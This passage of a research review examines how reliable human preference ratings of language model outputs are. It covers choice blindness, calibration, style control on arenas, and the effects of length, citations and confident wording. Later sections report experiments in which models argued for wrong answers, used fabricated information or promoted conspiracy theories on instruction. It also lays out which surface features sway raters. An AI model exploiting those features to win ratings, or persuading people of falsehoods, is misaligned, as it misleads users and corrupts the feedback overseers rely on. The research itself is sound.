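People sometimes don't notice when their own choice is misreported to them, which psychologists call choice blindness. In a 2005 experiment, psychologists asked participants to choose between two photographs of faces, then secretly handed them the one they had rejected and asked them to explain their choice. Participants noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, and many gave detailed reasons for a choice they hadn't made.

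In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) adapted the experiment to preference judgments of model output. Fifty people from the recruitment site Prolific each compared 20 pairs of short replies from HH-RLHF, a public dataset of conversations with AI assistants. After half of the choices, participants saw a new page with one reply, presented as the one they had chosen as better, and were asked why they chose it. On four of the 20 trials, it was the reply they had rejected. Participants pointed out only 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91% went unnoticed or at least unmentioned. Thirty-nine of the 50 participants never objected.

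One participant chose a reply explaining that people associated the planet Venus with the devil. The page then showed the rejected reply, which wrongly called Lucifer a planet, and the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

Wu concludes that the way a task elicits preferences shapes them, and that raters cannot reliably notice this. The participants' explanations only partly support this conclusion. In 21% of the swaps, the explanation drew on the reply that Wu had substituted, as in the Lucifer case. In 34.5%, it matched the reply the participant had originally chosen, which suggests that they remembered their choice and didn't read the new page closely. In another 35.5%, it was too vague to match to either reply. Forty per cent of participants also showed some awareness of the manipulation, either during the task or in a questionnaire afterwards, including nine who had never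 objected to a swap.

The procedure made swaps easy to miss. The page showed one reply with no A or B label, whereas professional annotation tools often keep both replies visible. Language models classified the raters' explanations, counting a swap as detected only if the rater explicitly said the reply was not the one they had chosen. Wu considers this task simple enough for language models, and two models gave the same classification in every case.

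A more basic objection is that the experiment tests attention and memory after a choice, not the choice itself. In ordinary annotation, the software records the rater's selection without swapping it, so 91% is not an error rate for preference data. Wu's interpretation would be much stronger if participants reversed their choices when shown the original pair again, and weaker if they repeated them, but Wu leaves such retests to future work. The experiment does cast doubt on using written explanations to check ratings, because the explanations participants gave after unnoticed swaps were no different in length or timing from explanations of choices they had actually made.

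### Do raters know which judgments to trust?

Unstable judgments would matter less if raters knew which ones to doubt. If a rater gives each of 40 outputs a 75% chance of being correct and 22 of them (55%) are, the rater's confidence exceeds their accuracy by 20 percentage points. A rater who said 55% every time would be perfectly calibrated, but their confidence wouldn't help anyone find the 18 wrong outputs. For that, raters must be more confident about correct outputs than about wrong ones, which researchers call discrimination. They can measure it with the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen correct output received a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect discrimination gives 1.

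Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured both qualities. In their first experiment, 122 people read questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the chance that the answer was correct. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 had answered multiple-choice exam questions, and GPT-4o had answered trivia questions. The researchers compared these estimates with each model's internal confidence, a probability they calculated from the model's output and did not show to participants.

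Participants could barely tell correct answers from wrong ones, with an AUC of about 0.59 to 0.60. The models' internal confidence distinguished them much better, at 0.75 to 0.78, so it contained information that participants could not get from the explanations. On the multiple-choice questions, participants also overestimated how often the models were right. They then answered these questions themselves and kept the model's answer in 82% of cases across both experiments. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right 39% of the time on the same questions.

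A second experiment with 179 people varied how long the explanations were and how much certainty they expressed. Longer explanations made people more confident without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. The AUC was 0.54 for long explanations, typically 64 to 115 words, and 0.57 for a bare statement such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]". People gave lower estimates when an explanation began with "I am not sure". A simulation using data already collected kept only the cases in which the wording matched the model's internal confidence. Calibration and discrimination both improved, but participants' own answers didn't become more accurate.

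The overconfidence in this study partly reflects the choice of questions. The researchers selected questions across the whole range of model confidence, so the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time. Readers who reasonably expected the models to do as well as they do on ordinary questions would have overestimated them. Newer models get far more of these questions right, so the same level of trust would now be more accurate. The choice of questions is a weaker explanation for readers' difficulty in telling right answers from wrong ones, because AUC, which measures that ability, doesn't depend on the share of answers that are correct.

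### Does feedback improve calibration?

People can learn to match their confidence to the evidence when someone tells them whether they were right. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025) showed 254 Czech speakers 17 pairs of passages, each about 100 words long. In each pair, a person had written one passage and GPT-4o the other. Participants chose the human passage and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. One group saw the correct answer after every pair, and the other got no feedback until the end.

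Participants who received feedback were right 65.1% of the time, compared with 55.4% for those who didn't. Average confidence was almost the same in both groups, at 4.2 and 4.3. Without feedback, people were least accurate when they were most confident, and they did worse than chance at the top of the confidence scale. With feedback, this pattern largely disappeared, and people who were very confident were usually right.

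The confident errors probably came from mistaken beliefs about how models write. Participants tended to assume that the passage they found easier to read was the human one, though this tendency was weaker among those who got feedback. Some participants who got no feedback were wrong on most pairs, which suggests they consistently applied a bad rule.

Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, tested whether people could learn to correct for an AI's misleading statements of confidence. Their 200 participants watched moving dots, saw an AI's guess about which colour had more dots and its stated confidence, and judged whether the guess was right. The two colours had equal numbers of dots, so the AI's stated confidence was the only useful clue. Participants learned the result after each of 50 trials.

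Calibration improved in all four versions of the experiment. When the AI was overconfident, participants' false positive rate fell from 62% in the first ten trials to 19% in the last ten. Their overall accuracy rose from 55% to 87%. When the AI was right more often at low confidence than at high confidence, 44% of participants failed to learn the pattern, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other versions.

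Neither experiment trained people to judge whether a model's prose was correct. Li and Steyvers gave their participants a single number that was a very reliable guide once they understood it, whereas a rater reading an essay has many weak clues. Both experiments also needed the right answer to be available immediately. Developers can give raters immediate feedback on questions with gold labels, but it is unknown how well the improvement carries over to questions without them.

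### What averaging repairs

Hiring more raters reduces random error but not a bias they share. A simple model adds a third source of error, the habits of individual raters:

rating = quality + shared bias + personal bias + momentary noise

Errors in a person's ratings can come from momentary noise, which changes each time they rate something, or from personal bias, a lasting habit such as being strict. Asking one person repeatedly averages out only the noise, while asking many people also averages out their biases if these point in different directions.

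If the noise in a single rating has a standard deviation of s, the noise in the average of n independent ratings has a standard deviation of s/√n. If s is 20 points, averaging four ratings reduces the standard deviation to 10 points, and averaging 100 reduces it to 2. In the personality questionnaire, for example, participants repeated only 58% of their individual answers after two weeks, but their trait scores, which combine several answers, had a correlation of 0.88 between the two occasions.

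Suppose the shorter of two answers is really 5 points better, but every rater adds 8 points to the longer one because of its length. The longer answer will then lead by 3 points on average. If each score also has independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 20 points, a single rater will prefer the longer answer 54% of the time. The average of 100 raters will favour it 86% of the time, and the average of 400 will favour it 98% of the time. Adding raters reduces the noise but not the bias they share, so the worse answer becomes more likely to win.

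Real ratings appear to contain both shared and personal tendencies. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, analysed 29,347 of the PRISM ratings, from 1,396 people. The ratings were associated at least as strongly with length, formatting and refusal language as with text-based measures of the qualities participants had been asked about in a survey, such as factuality. People also differed consistently in how much weight they gave to length. Averaging over many raters would even out those differences but preserve the overall association between length and ratings, which is a bias only if the longer replies were no better.

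Averaging also fails when raters' errors lean in one direction or when raters have no preference to measure. In PluriHarms, the less consistent annotators gave lower harm scores, so their errors didn't cancel out and including them lowered the average. If people have no real opinion of a routine greeting, averaging 1,000 ratings of it gives a precise number that doesn't represent a preference. Asking the same raters again can reveal this kind of instability, but it can't reveal a bias they share.

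## How much do length, formatting and citations sway raters?

Adding raters can't remove a preference they share, so researchers try to measure such preferences and subtract their effect from the results. They usually start with length and formatting, because a program can count words and bold phrases without judging the answer. Votes clearly correlate with these features, but showing that raters are wrong to reward them is much harder.

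### How style control works

The ordinary Bradley–Terry model predicts each vote from two scores, one for each language model. Style control adds terms for differences in how the two answers look. If a and b are the scores of language models A and B, then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b + g₁d₁ + g₂d₂ + …))

Each d is the difference between the two answers on one feature, such as A's length minus B's, measured in standard deviations. Each g is the weight of that feature. The fitting procedure finds the weights and scores that together make the observed votes most probable. It can separate the weights from the scores because the same language model writes longer answers to some prompts than to others.

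Suppose A beats B in 60% of votes, which puts A's score 0.41 above B's in the ordinary model. Suppose A's answers are also always one standard deviation longer than B's, and length has a weight of 0.2. Style control attributes 0.2 of A's lead to length and leaves 0.21. It therefore predicts that A would win about 55% of votes if their answers were equally long.

Researchers often express a weight as a change in the odds, which are the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing. With a weight of g, a lead of one standard deviation multiplies the odds by e^g. A weight of 0.2 therefore raises the odds by 22%, which lifts the chance of winning an otherwise even contest from 50% to 55%.

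### Which features go with winning

LMArena's ranking changed when researchers first applied style control to it in 2024, but they couldn't tell whether they had removed a bias or a real sign of quality. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) extended the method to more features, using votes from Compar:IA, an arena run by the French government. As on LMArena, users compare two unnamed models and can continue the conversation before they vote. They analysed 137,293 French-language votes with a clear winner and ranked 116 models. For each vote, they reconstructed only the text the user could see when voting, because 11% of the conversations continued after the vote.

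The researchers measured formatting, length, readability, sentence structure and vocabulary variety. To measure variety, they divided the number of different words by the total number of words within a 50-word window that moved through the text, then averaged the results. They used a window because the ratio for a whole answer falls as the answer gets longer and common words recur. On the windowed measure, long answers scored about the same as short ones.

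The table shows how an answer's odds of winning change with a one-standard-deviation lead in each formatting feature. The first column covers each feature alone, the second covers all five together, and the third adds length and the language measures. All three adjust for which language model wrote each answer.

| Feature | Alone | With other formatting | With length and language |
|---|---|---|---|
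| Bold text | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
| Headers | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% |
| Emoji | +8.8% | +3.5% | +3.3% |
| Code blocks | +4.8% | +0.8% | +2.4% |

Apart from a small rise for code blocks in the last column, the figures shrink from left to right because the features tend to occur together. A long answer usually has more lists and bold text, so the figure for a feature tested alone includes some of the effect of the others. Once the researchers included everything, the figure for lists could have been due to chance. They warn against reading any of these numbers as the effect of adding one feature to an otherwise unchanged answer.

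In the joint analysis of the 127,092 votes with complete measurements, length raised the odds of winning by 8.3% and vocabulary variety by 16.8%. These effects on a single vote are modest. In an otherwise even contest, a response with one standard deviation more bold text has a 52.6% chance of winning, and one with one standard deviation more variety has a 53.9% chance. But a language model that formats heavily has the advantage in nearly every contest, so small effects can add up to a large change in rank. The full adjustment moved 36 of the 116 models by ten or more places. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, which formats heavily, fell 48 places, while the company's more concise GPT-5.3 rose 43.

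Vocabulary variety is hard to interpret as presentation, because technical terms and details specific to a topic also increase it, and a user may reasonably want both. When Zilinskas and colleagues left out capitalised words, as a rough way of removing names, variety still raised the odds by 13.3%.

### Why a correlation with length does not show bias

A longer answer may win because it is more complete. Suppose users care only about completeness and choose the more complete answer 70% of the time. If the more complete answer is also the longer one in 90% of pairs, the longer answer will win 66% of votes (0.9 × 70% + 0.1 × 30%). A statistical model that includes length but not completeness will give length a positive weight, so style control will lower the scores of language models that write complete answers.

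Language models that used more formatting tended to have higher scores on Compar:IA before any adjustment, with a correlation of 0.60. That could mean that formatting wins votes, or that better models organise their answers more clearly. Statisticians call this an identification problem. Both explanations predict the same data, so collecting more votes of the same kind can't show which is correct.

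Some patterns in the French votes look like sensible judgment. Among shorter answers, being one standard deviation longer than the competing answer raised the odds of winning by 44.6%, compared with 6.3% among longer ones. Users who wanted complete answers would vote this way, because an extra paragraph usually adds more to a short answer than to a long one. Code blocks raised the odds of winning by 13.1% on coding requests and lowered them by 6.1% on writing requests, though the researchers sorted the requests with keyword rules they had not validated.

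Bold text is more likely to be a superficial influence. It raised the odds of winning by 15.8% when users voted after one exchange, but by only 3.1% when they voted after several. The effect of vocabulary variety fell only from 16.2% to 13.7%. Zilinskas and colleagues suggest that visible structure may matter less once a user has seen how each model follows instructions and responds to corrections. But users choose whether to continue, so the shorter and longer conversations may have involved different questions and goals.

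Style control didn't make the ranking agree better with tests that don't depend on votes, as it should have if it mainly removed bias. Across 38 models, the raw ranking had a rank correlation of 0.717 with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a broad measure of what models can do. The correlation was 0.703 after adjusting for formatting and 0.635 after the full adjustment. Adjusting for formatting lowered the correlation with all seven outside benchmarks the researchers used, although each drop was small enough to be due to chance.

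This comparison is not decisive either, because many users want something other than the skills that benchmarks test, and the outside scores did not cover the models whose ranks changed most. On the live Compar:IA leaderboard in July 2026, switching on style control moved GPT-5.3 from 47th place to first, but the researchers had no matching index score for it. They recommend publishing the raw and adjusted rankings side by side. They say an arena would have to vary formatting at random while keeping the content fixed to find out whether formatting itself changes votes.

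### Lawyers' choices in JudgmentBench

Yang and colleagues ran a related experiment on length after using their benchmark, JudgmentBench, to compare two rating formats. For the comparison, they had a language model produce legal work at three built-in quality levels for each of 30 tasks, and they recruited 51 lawyers with a median of ten years' experience. For each task, a lawyer either scored one output from each level against a rubric or compared the same three outputs in pairs, with no ties allowed. The lawyers gave 1,539 rubric scores and made 1,530 pairwise choices.

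Raters chose the output from the higher quality level 66.9% of the time in pairwise comparisons, and scored it higher 54.2% of the time with a rubric, counting ties as half. Pairwise comparisons were also quicker, taking a median of 1.9 minutes per judgment against 4.7 minutes with a rubric.

The gap between pairwise choice and rubrics was much wider when the researchers pooled all the lawyers' judgments on a task. They ranked the three levels by the pooled results and measured that ranking's correlation with the intended order, where 1 is a perfect match and −1 is a complete reversal. The correlation averaged 0.908 across tasks for pairwise choice and 0.150 for rubrics.

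Individual lawyers were right two times in three, but together they came close to the intended order because their judgments were pooled. About 17 lawyers compared each pair of levels on each task. If each is right 66.9% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority will be right about 93% of the time. But we can't tell from a correlation of 0.908 whether the lawyers were responding to quality or to something that accompanied it.

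The rubrics did poorly partly because many criteria didn't separate the outputs. When the researchers compared two outputs from different levels on a single criterion, both received the same number of points about three-quarters of the time. Removing the penalties for errors made little difference. In five rubrics that the researchers examined, 80% of the items matched one of the six qualities they had varied, most often completeness, so the problem wasn't simply that the rubrics covered the wrong qualities. Different rubrics might still have done better.

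The longer output was the better one in 99.3% of the pairwise comparisons. A typical "excellent" output was about twice as long as an "intermediate" one for the same task. The lawyers matched the intended order in only 66.9% of comparisons, so they didn't always pick the longer output. They chose the better output only slightly more often when the difference in length was largest (65.7%) than when it was smallest (64.0%). These results don't show how often length changed their choice.

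### What happened when the worse answer was longer

To find out, Yang and colleagues kept each excellent output and generated a new version of the intermediate one at the same quality setting. The new version was longer than the excellent output by about as much as the old one had been shorter. For example, if the excellent output had 1,000 words and the old intermediate one had 500, the new version would have about 1,500. Twelve of the original lawyers judged 300 of these new pairs, each matched to a pair they had judged before.

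The lawyers chose the excellent output in 70.3% of the original pairs but in only 43.7% of the new ones, where they usually chose the longer but supposedly weaker output. The drop was larger when the weaker output was intermediate (from 74.4% to 42.8%) than when it was good (from 64.2% to 45.0%).

The researchers used a simple calculation to divide the original advantage into two parts. L is the part that goes with length, and Q is everything else that favours the excellent output. Length helps the excellent output before the reversal and hurts it afterwards:

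70.3 = 50 + Q + L

43.7 = 50 + Q − L

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives 2L = 26.6, so L is 13.3 percentage points. Adding them gives 114 = 100 + 2Q, so Q is 7.0 points. Length therefore accounts for about 66% of the original 20.3-point advantage over chance. On these figures, lawyers would choose the excellent output 57% of the time if both outputs were equally long.

The calculation assumes that being longer helps the excellent output exactly as much as being shorter hurts it, and that the reversal leaves Q unchanged. The second assumption is doubtful, because a language model that has to write three times as many words may add useful analysis. If the new versions were good enough to reduce Q to zero, the second equation would make L only 6.3 points, and length would account for 31% of the original advantage. If the extra words were padding that raised Q by five points,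 L would be 15.8 points and length would account for 78%.

Even if the assumptions hold, 12 lawyers are too few for a precise estimate. The 95% confidence interval for the share associated with length runs from about 44% to 94%. The experiment is strong evidence that lengthening the weaker output changed lawyers' choices, but weaker evidence that they made a mistake, because some of the longer versions may have been better legal work than the label "intermediate" implies.

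The reversal also weakens the case for pairwise choice over rubrics. The estimated 57% for outputs of equal length is not far above the rubrics' 54.2% in the main experiment. The comparison is rough because the outputs that lawyers scored with rubrics also differed in length, and the follow-up used only pairwise choices. Yang and colleagues suggest that lawyers may have saved time partly by using shortcuts such as length.

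### Do raters reward citations that don't support the claim?

Citations let readers check an answer, but only if they open the sources. *SEARCH ARENA* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) examines how citations relate to votes on answers from language models that can search the web. Its platform collected 12,652 votes over seven weeks in 2025. The 11,650 users came from 136 countries and asked whatever they liked. The researchers added citation features to the Bradley–Terry model, just as style control adds length and bold text.

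They also checked whether the cited web pages supported the answers in a sample of about 800 conversations. A language model split each answer into claims, compared each claim with the page cited for it, and labelled the page as supporting, irrelevant or contradicting.

*SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar analysis from a platform for questions about scientific literature. The platform's 102 initial raters were researchers, mostly graduate students, each with at least two peer-reviewed publications. The citation analysis covered 3,000 of their votes and grouped irrelevant and contradicting citations together.

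The table gives the weights from the two analyses. A positive weight means that answers with more of the feature tended to win.

| Feature | Search Arena | SciArena |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.334 | 0.141 |
| Number of citations | 0.209 | 0.039 |
| Supporting citations | 0.29 | 0.155 |
| Irrelevant citations | 0.27 | −0.154 (with contradicting) |
| Contradicting citations | no clear effect | counted with irrelevant |

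On Search Arena, irrelevant citations correlated with winning almost as strongly as supporting citations did. Miroyan and colleagues conclude that the mere presence of citations may influence users. The researchers who voted on SciArena, by contrast, favoured answers whose citations supported the text and penalised those whose citations did not.

The Search Arena result may overstate the appeal of irrelevant citations. Longer answers have room for more citations of every kind, and Miroyan and colleagues appear to have estimated the citation weights without controlling for length. Some of the 0.27 could therefore reflect a preference for longer answers. The citations counted as irrelevant also included pages on a related subject and pages that supported slightly less than the answer claimed. Users could miss such errors even if they opened the page.

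### What else differs between the two platforms

The researchers' expertise may not explain the difference, because the platforms also differ in several other ways. On Search Arena, each language model ran its own search, so an answer with more citations may have come from a more thorough search. A version of Perplexity's Sonar Pro that retrieved more web content won 63.9% of its contests, compared with 57.6% for the standard version. Users who favoured the first version's answers may have been responding to better information. SciArena gave both language models the same set of excerpts from papers, so a longer list of citations could not indicate a wider search.

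The sources and questions also differed. Search Arena answers cited the open web, including social media and blogs, while SciArena answers cited only scholarly papers. Many Search Arena users wanted recommendations, creative writing or practical help, where the accuracy of each citation may matter little. SciArena users asked questions about the literature, so they were partly asking for the right papers.

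SciArena also removed bold text and other formatting from its answers and gave every citation the same style, so raters saw fewer visual differences. Its initial raters had an hour of training. Zhao and colleagues interpret the lower weight for length as a sign of more reliable preference data, but the plain format or the type of question could also have lowered it.

Careless voting is a less likely explanation. It would add noise to Search Arena's votes and pull its weights towards zero, but its weights for length and number of citations are the larger ones. The votes were also not simply random. When three experts reviewed 100 Search Arena comparisons, they agreed with the user's choice 68% of the time, excluding ties. On SciArena, a second expert in a similar field agreed with the first 82% of the time.

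How the researchers counted citations may also matter. A contradicting citation is a more serious fault than an irrelevant one, so SciArena's raters may have reacted mainly to contradictions. Neither team had the other platform's raters judge its answers, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of expertise.

### Why more citations can count against an answer

A later analysis of SciArena found that citation count worked against an answer once other features were held fixed. Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, examined 12,249 votes in which both answers contained citations and one clearly won. They separated the number of citations from their diversity, which they measured with Shannon entropy:

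diversity = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of an answer's citations that go to source i. An answer that cites one paper four times has a diversity of 0, while one that cites four papers once each has a diversity of 2.

Hou and colleagues found that a one-standard-deviation lead in diversity raised an answer's chance of winning by 1.8 percentage points, while the same lead in citation count lowered it by 3.5 points. Length had no clear effect. They estimated the effect of citation count while holding diversity, length and the amount of unique content fixed, so their result is not directly comparable to the small positive weight that Zhao and colleagues found for citation count.

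An answer that cites four papers three times each has 12 citations, but its diversity is still 2. When diversity is fixed, a higher citation count therefore often means the answer cites the same papers again. Researchers may find this repetition distracting but still value a wider range of sources. The earlier analysis did not separate these two effects, so the benefit of more sources could offset the drawback of repetition.

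Hou and colleagues found that diversity and citation count had effects in the same directions in ResearchQA, another set of scientific questions, where 31 annotators with doctorates or working towards them judged the answers. In its 169 usable comparisons, diversity raised an answer's chance of winning by 11.7 points and citation count lowered it by 6.5. Length raised it by 21.4 points, in sharp contrast to SciArena, so specialists can still prefer long answers.

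The size of that length effect is uncertain. Every ResearchQA comparison was between the same two language models, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the analysis did not include a separate score for each. If one model wrote longer answers and was also better for other reasons, the analysis would attribute some of its advantage to length. The results from both datasets are correlations, and the researchers did not change the citations and ask people to judge again.

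ResearchQA's annotators also penalised citations that did not match the reference list, such as a numbered citation with no entry. A one-standard-deviation increase in these mismatches lowered an answer's chance of winning by 10.1 points. Raters can spot a missing entry in the answer itself, but they have to read the source to tell whether a citation is relevant.

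## Do raters accept wrong answers that are confident or persuasive?

Unlike a missing reference, most factual errors are hard to spot unless the rater already knows the facts or looks them up. Otherwise, raters can judge only by the wording and the argument, and either can lead them to accept more wrong answers. People do resist padding and jargon better than reward models do.

### Assertive answers

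Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, used hidden instructions to vary the tone of five language models' answers. One instruction was to respond "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively", and another was to be cautious and uncertain. Two more were to use complex or very simple language. The models summarised news articles, wrote product descriptions and answered how-to questions. Crowd workers, who were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, then marked the errors in each answer.

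A change of tone might also change how many errors a model makes, so the three researchers checked 300 of the examples themselves and used their labels to estimate the true error rate. The table gives the share of answers with a factual error, excluding refusals.

| Hidden instruction | Workers' figure | Researchers' figure | Wrong answers missed (at least) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 79% |
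| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 43% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 91% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% | 80% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% | 76% |

The last column is calculated from the other two and gives the lowest possible false positive rate, meaning the share of wrong answers that workers missed. For example, 24.6% of assertive answers were wrong, but workers flagged only 2.2% of all assertive answers. Even if every flagged answer was wrong, workers missed 22.4 of every 24.6 wrong answers, or 91%. This minimum was high for ordinary answers, higher for assertive ones and much lower for cautious ones. Complex language made little difference, so there is no sign here that technical wording hid errors.

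The exact percentages are uncertain because the researchers' figures rest on about 60 answers per instruction, and the researchers knew what they expected to find. Cautious answers also tended to be shorter, with fewer factual statements to get wrong. But the workers reported the fewest errors in the assertive answers, where the researchers found about twice as many as in the cautious ones. In a later experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, people trusted an answer less when its explanation began with "I am not sure", which supports the finding about tone.

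Workers also let their general impression of an answer affect their judgment of its facts. In an earlier experiment, Hosking and colleagues included answers that a model had written for a different prompt. Workers correctly marked these as irrelevant, but they also reported more factual errors in them, even though being off topic doesn't make a statement false. When a separate group gave overall scores, factual errors lowered the scores much less than refusals did.

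### Padding, jargon and vagueness

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested five features of writing, other than assertiveness, that might mislead raters. It used pairs of answers that differed mainly in one feature. To make each pair, GPT-4o rewrote an answer to add the feature, then rewrote the result to remove it. Raters compared the two rewritten versions, so any side effects of rewriting should appear in both. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature, and the researchers compared the majority's choices with those of four reward models.

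People chose the longer version in 33.7% of pairs, while the reward models chose it in 60.1%. People chose the version with more jargon in 20.9% of pairs, and the reward models chose it in 47.5%. The reward models also chose the vaguer version about 61% of the time, far more often than people did. Both people and reward models chose the version with a list structure about 90% of the time. People chose the more flattering version about half the time, slightly more often than the reward models did.

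When the instruction was to make an answer longer but change nothing else, people picked the shorter version two times in three. This suggests that people don't simply like length, at least when they can see that it adds nothing. Longer answers tend to win on public leaderboards, perhaps partly because the extra words there often add content. These raters may have been more careful than leaderboard voters, because they had passed an assessment for AI tasks and had to justify each choice in writing.

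The raters often disagreed, however. Bharadwaj and colleagues counted a unanimous vote as full agreement and a two-to-one vote as two-thirds agreement. Average agreement was 71.9% for length, which means all three raters agreed on only about 16% of the pairs with a clear majority. For jargon, all three agreed on about 32%. The preference for shorter, plainer answers is clear across many pairs, but one rater's choice is weak evidence about any single pair.

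The evidence on vagueness comes from three of the researchers, who judged the pairs themselves because many crowd workers could not have assessed questions about research on language processing. Their dislike of vague answers doesn't show that ordinary raters dislike them too. Someone who doesn't know the subject may be impressed by a broad overview, which contains few specific claims that could turn out to be false.

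The reward models were trained on a large collection of earlier preference judgments, not on judgments from the people in this study. In a sample of 2,500 pairs from that collection, when only one answer contained jargon, that answer was preferred 54.4% of the time. Bharadwaj and colleagues suspect that reward models amplify such slight tendencies. Jargon may also accompany real expertise in ordinary answers, so a model could learn to reward the jargon instead of the expertise. Either way, a bias in a reward model is not good evidence that human raters share it to the same degree.

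These pairs tested which style people liked, and neither version had to be wrong. A rater who dislikes jargon might still believe a false statement that contains it. Hosking and colleagues' results on complex language are more relevant to that question, and also suggest that jargon does less harm than an assertive tone.

### Arguments for and against an answer

Language models usually give reasons for their answers, and these can be persuasive even when the answer is wrong. In *Arguments that Alter Minds*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) measured this with questions anyone can judge. They took 100 questions from two tests of common sense and chose one right and one wrong answer to each. GPT-4o then wrote one argument for and one against each answer. One question asked where a person without a car might listen to talk radio in private. The right answer was a bedroom, and the argument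 against it was that people often share bedrooms.

Five people rated each answer alongside each set of arguments, on a scale from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely). The table gives the average ratings for the 50 questions about social situations.

| Arguments shown | Right answer | Wrong answer | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.10 | 2.34 | 1.76 |
| For the answer | 3.84 | 2.81 | 1.03 |
| Against the answer | 2.72 | 1.85 | 0.87 |
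| Both | 3.36 | 2.39 | 0.97 |

A supporting argument raised the rating of a wrong answer by about half a point and lowered the rating of a right answer by about a quarter of a point. Palta and colleagues suggest that right answers lost points because arguing for something obvious makes people wonder whether it is really obvious. Supporting arguments had similar effects on the other 50 questions, which covered general knowledge of everyday life, and cut the gap between the ratings of right and wrong answers there from 1.94 points to 1.05.

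The ratings without arguments came from an earlier study, so differences between the two groups of raters could explain some of these changes. Comparing the ratings given with supporting arguments to those given with opposing arguments avoids that problem. Wrong answers to the social questions scored 2.81 with a supporting argument and 1.85 with an opposing one, a difference of almost one point on a five-point scale.

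Some changes in ratings were reasonable, because everyday questions leave details open and an argument can draw attention to a circumstance the rater had overlooked. But the arguments added no facts about the situation, and a measure of plausibility should separate good answers from bad ones. These results suggest that if a model argues for every answer it gives, as assistants often do, its right and wrong answers will receive more similar ratings. People still rated the right answers higher on average in every condition.

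### Persuading paid quiz-takers

People might resist a bad argument if being wrong cost them money. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), 888 people took a quiz of ten two-option questions and earned a reward for correct answers. Some worked alone, while others chatted with either a human persuader or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The persuader argued for the right answer on some randomly chosen questions and for the wrong answer on the rest. The researchers paid the human persuaders for success. They warned quiz-takers that their partner might be an AI and might not be helpful, and banned them from searching the web.

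People working alone got 70.2% of questions right. Accuracy rose to 82.4% when Claude argued for the right answer and fell to 55.1% when it argued for the wrong one. The human persuaders had smaller effects, raising accuracy to 78.0% and lowering it to 62.4%. A follow-up using DeepSeek v3 and partly different questions had similar results, with accuracy of 75.3% for people working alone, 83.6% with truthful persuasion and 57.8% with deceptive persuasion.

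Claude's messages averaged 70 words per question, compared with 14 for the human persuaders. They also used more words such as "completely" and "totally". In an exploratory analysis, Liu and colleagues linked this extreme wording to about 1.5 points of Claude's roughly 8-point advantage in getting people to choose the answer it argued for, which leaves most of the advantage unexplained. Words expressing caution did not predict how often people went along with the persuader. The researchers counted words without considering how the persuader used them, and something else that occurred alongside the extreme wording may have persuaded people.

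Quiz-takers became harder to mislead as the quiz went on. Claude's success rate when arguing for wrong answers fell by about 1.6 percentage points with each question, but showed no clear decline when it argued for right ones. People who remained very sure of the right answer while Claude argued against it were less likely to follow Claude afterwards. A rater who sees many outputs from one known source may become sceptical in the same way, though this is harder in blind comparisons.

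### Many claims, some of them false

A larger set of experiments suggests that persuasive messages work partly by supplying a lot of information. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 language models discuss 707 political issues with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom. They told each model which position to argue for and randomly assigned it one of eight persuasion strategies. They then measured how far people's agreement with that position, on a 0 to 100 scale, differed from a control group's.

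The most persuasive strategy was to give facts and evidence, which moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the model was told only to be as persuasive as it could. Across strategies, each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion. The researchers assigned the strategies at random but did not vary the number of claims separately, so something else about the information-heavy conversations may have contributed.

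When models made more claims, the claims were often less accurate. A March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation when it followed the information strategy, and fewer than 10 with the other strategies. Its accuracy was 62% with the information strategy and 78% with the others. Hackenburg and colleagues used another language model to judge accuracy, and its scores agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers.

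The false claims did not appear to cause the extra persuasion. Telling one model to use fabricated information raised the share of inaccurate claims by 2.5 percentage points but did not increase persuasion. For a given number of claims, conversations with more false ones were no more persuasive. This is still a concern for human ratings, because if people had noticed the errors, more false claims should have made the model less persuasive, and there was no clear sign of that.

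True facts can often support a political position, but fewer of them support a false theory. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discuss it with a model. In the first experiment, a version of GPT-4o without safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points out of 100 when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 when it argued against. A standard version of GPT-4o produced similar results.

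In a further experiment, the researchers told the standard model to use only accurate arguments. It then raised belief by 4.6 points when arguing for a theory but still lowered it by 11.0 when arguing against. The share of clearly false claims in its arguments for the theories was 5.9%, compared with 22.8% without that instruction. The instruction therefore made the model much less effective at promoting theories that were usually false, but only slightly less effective at debunking them. When the model was free to invent evidence, people had not resisted its arguments for the theories more than its arguments against them.

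### From being persuaded to giving a grade

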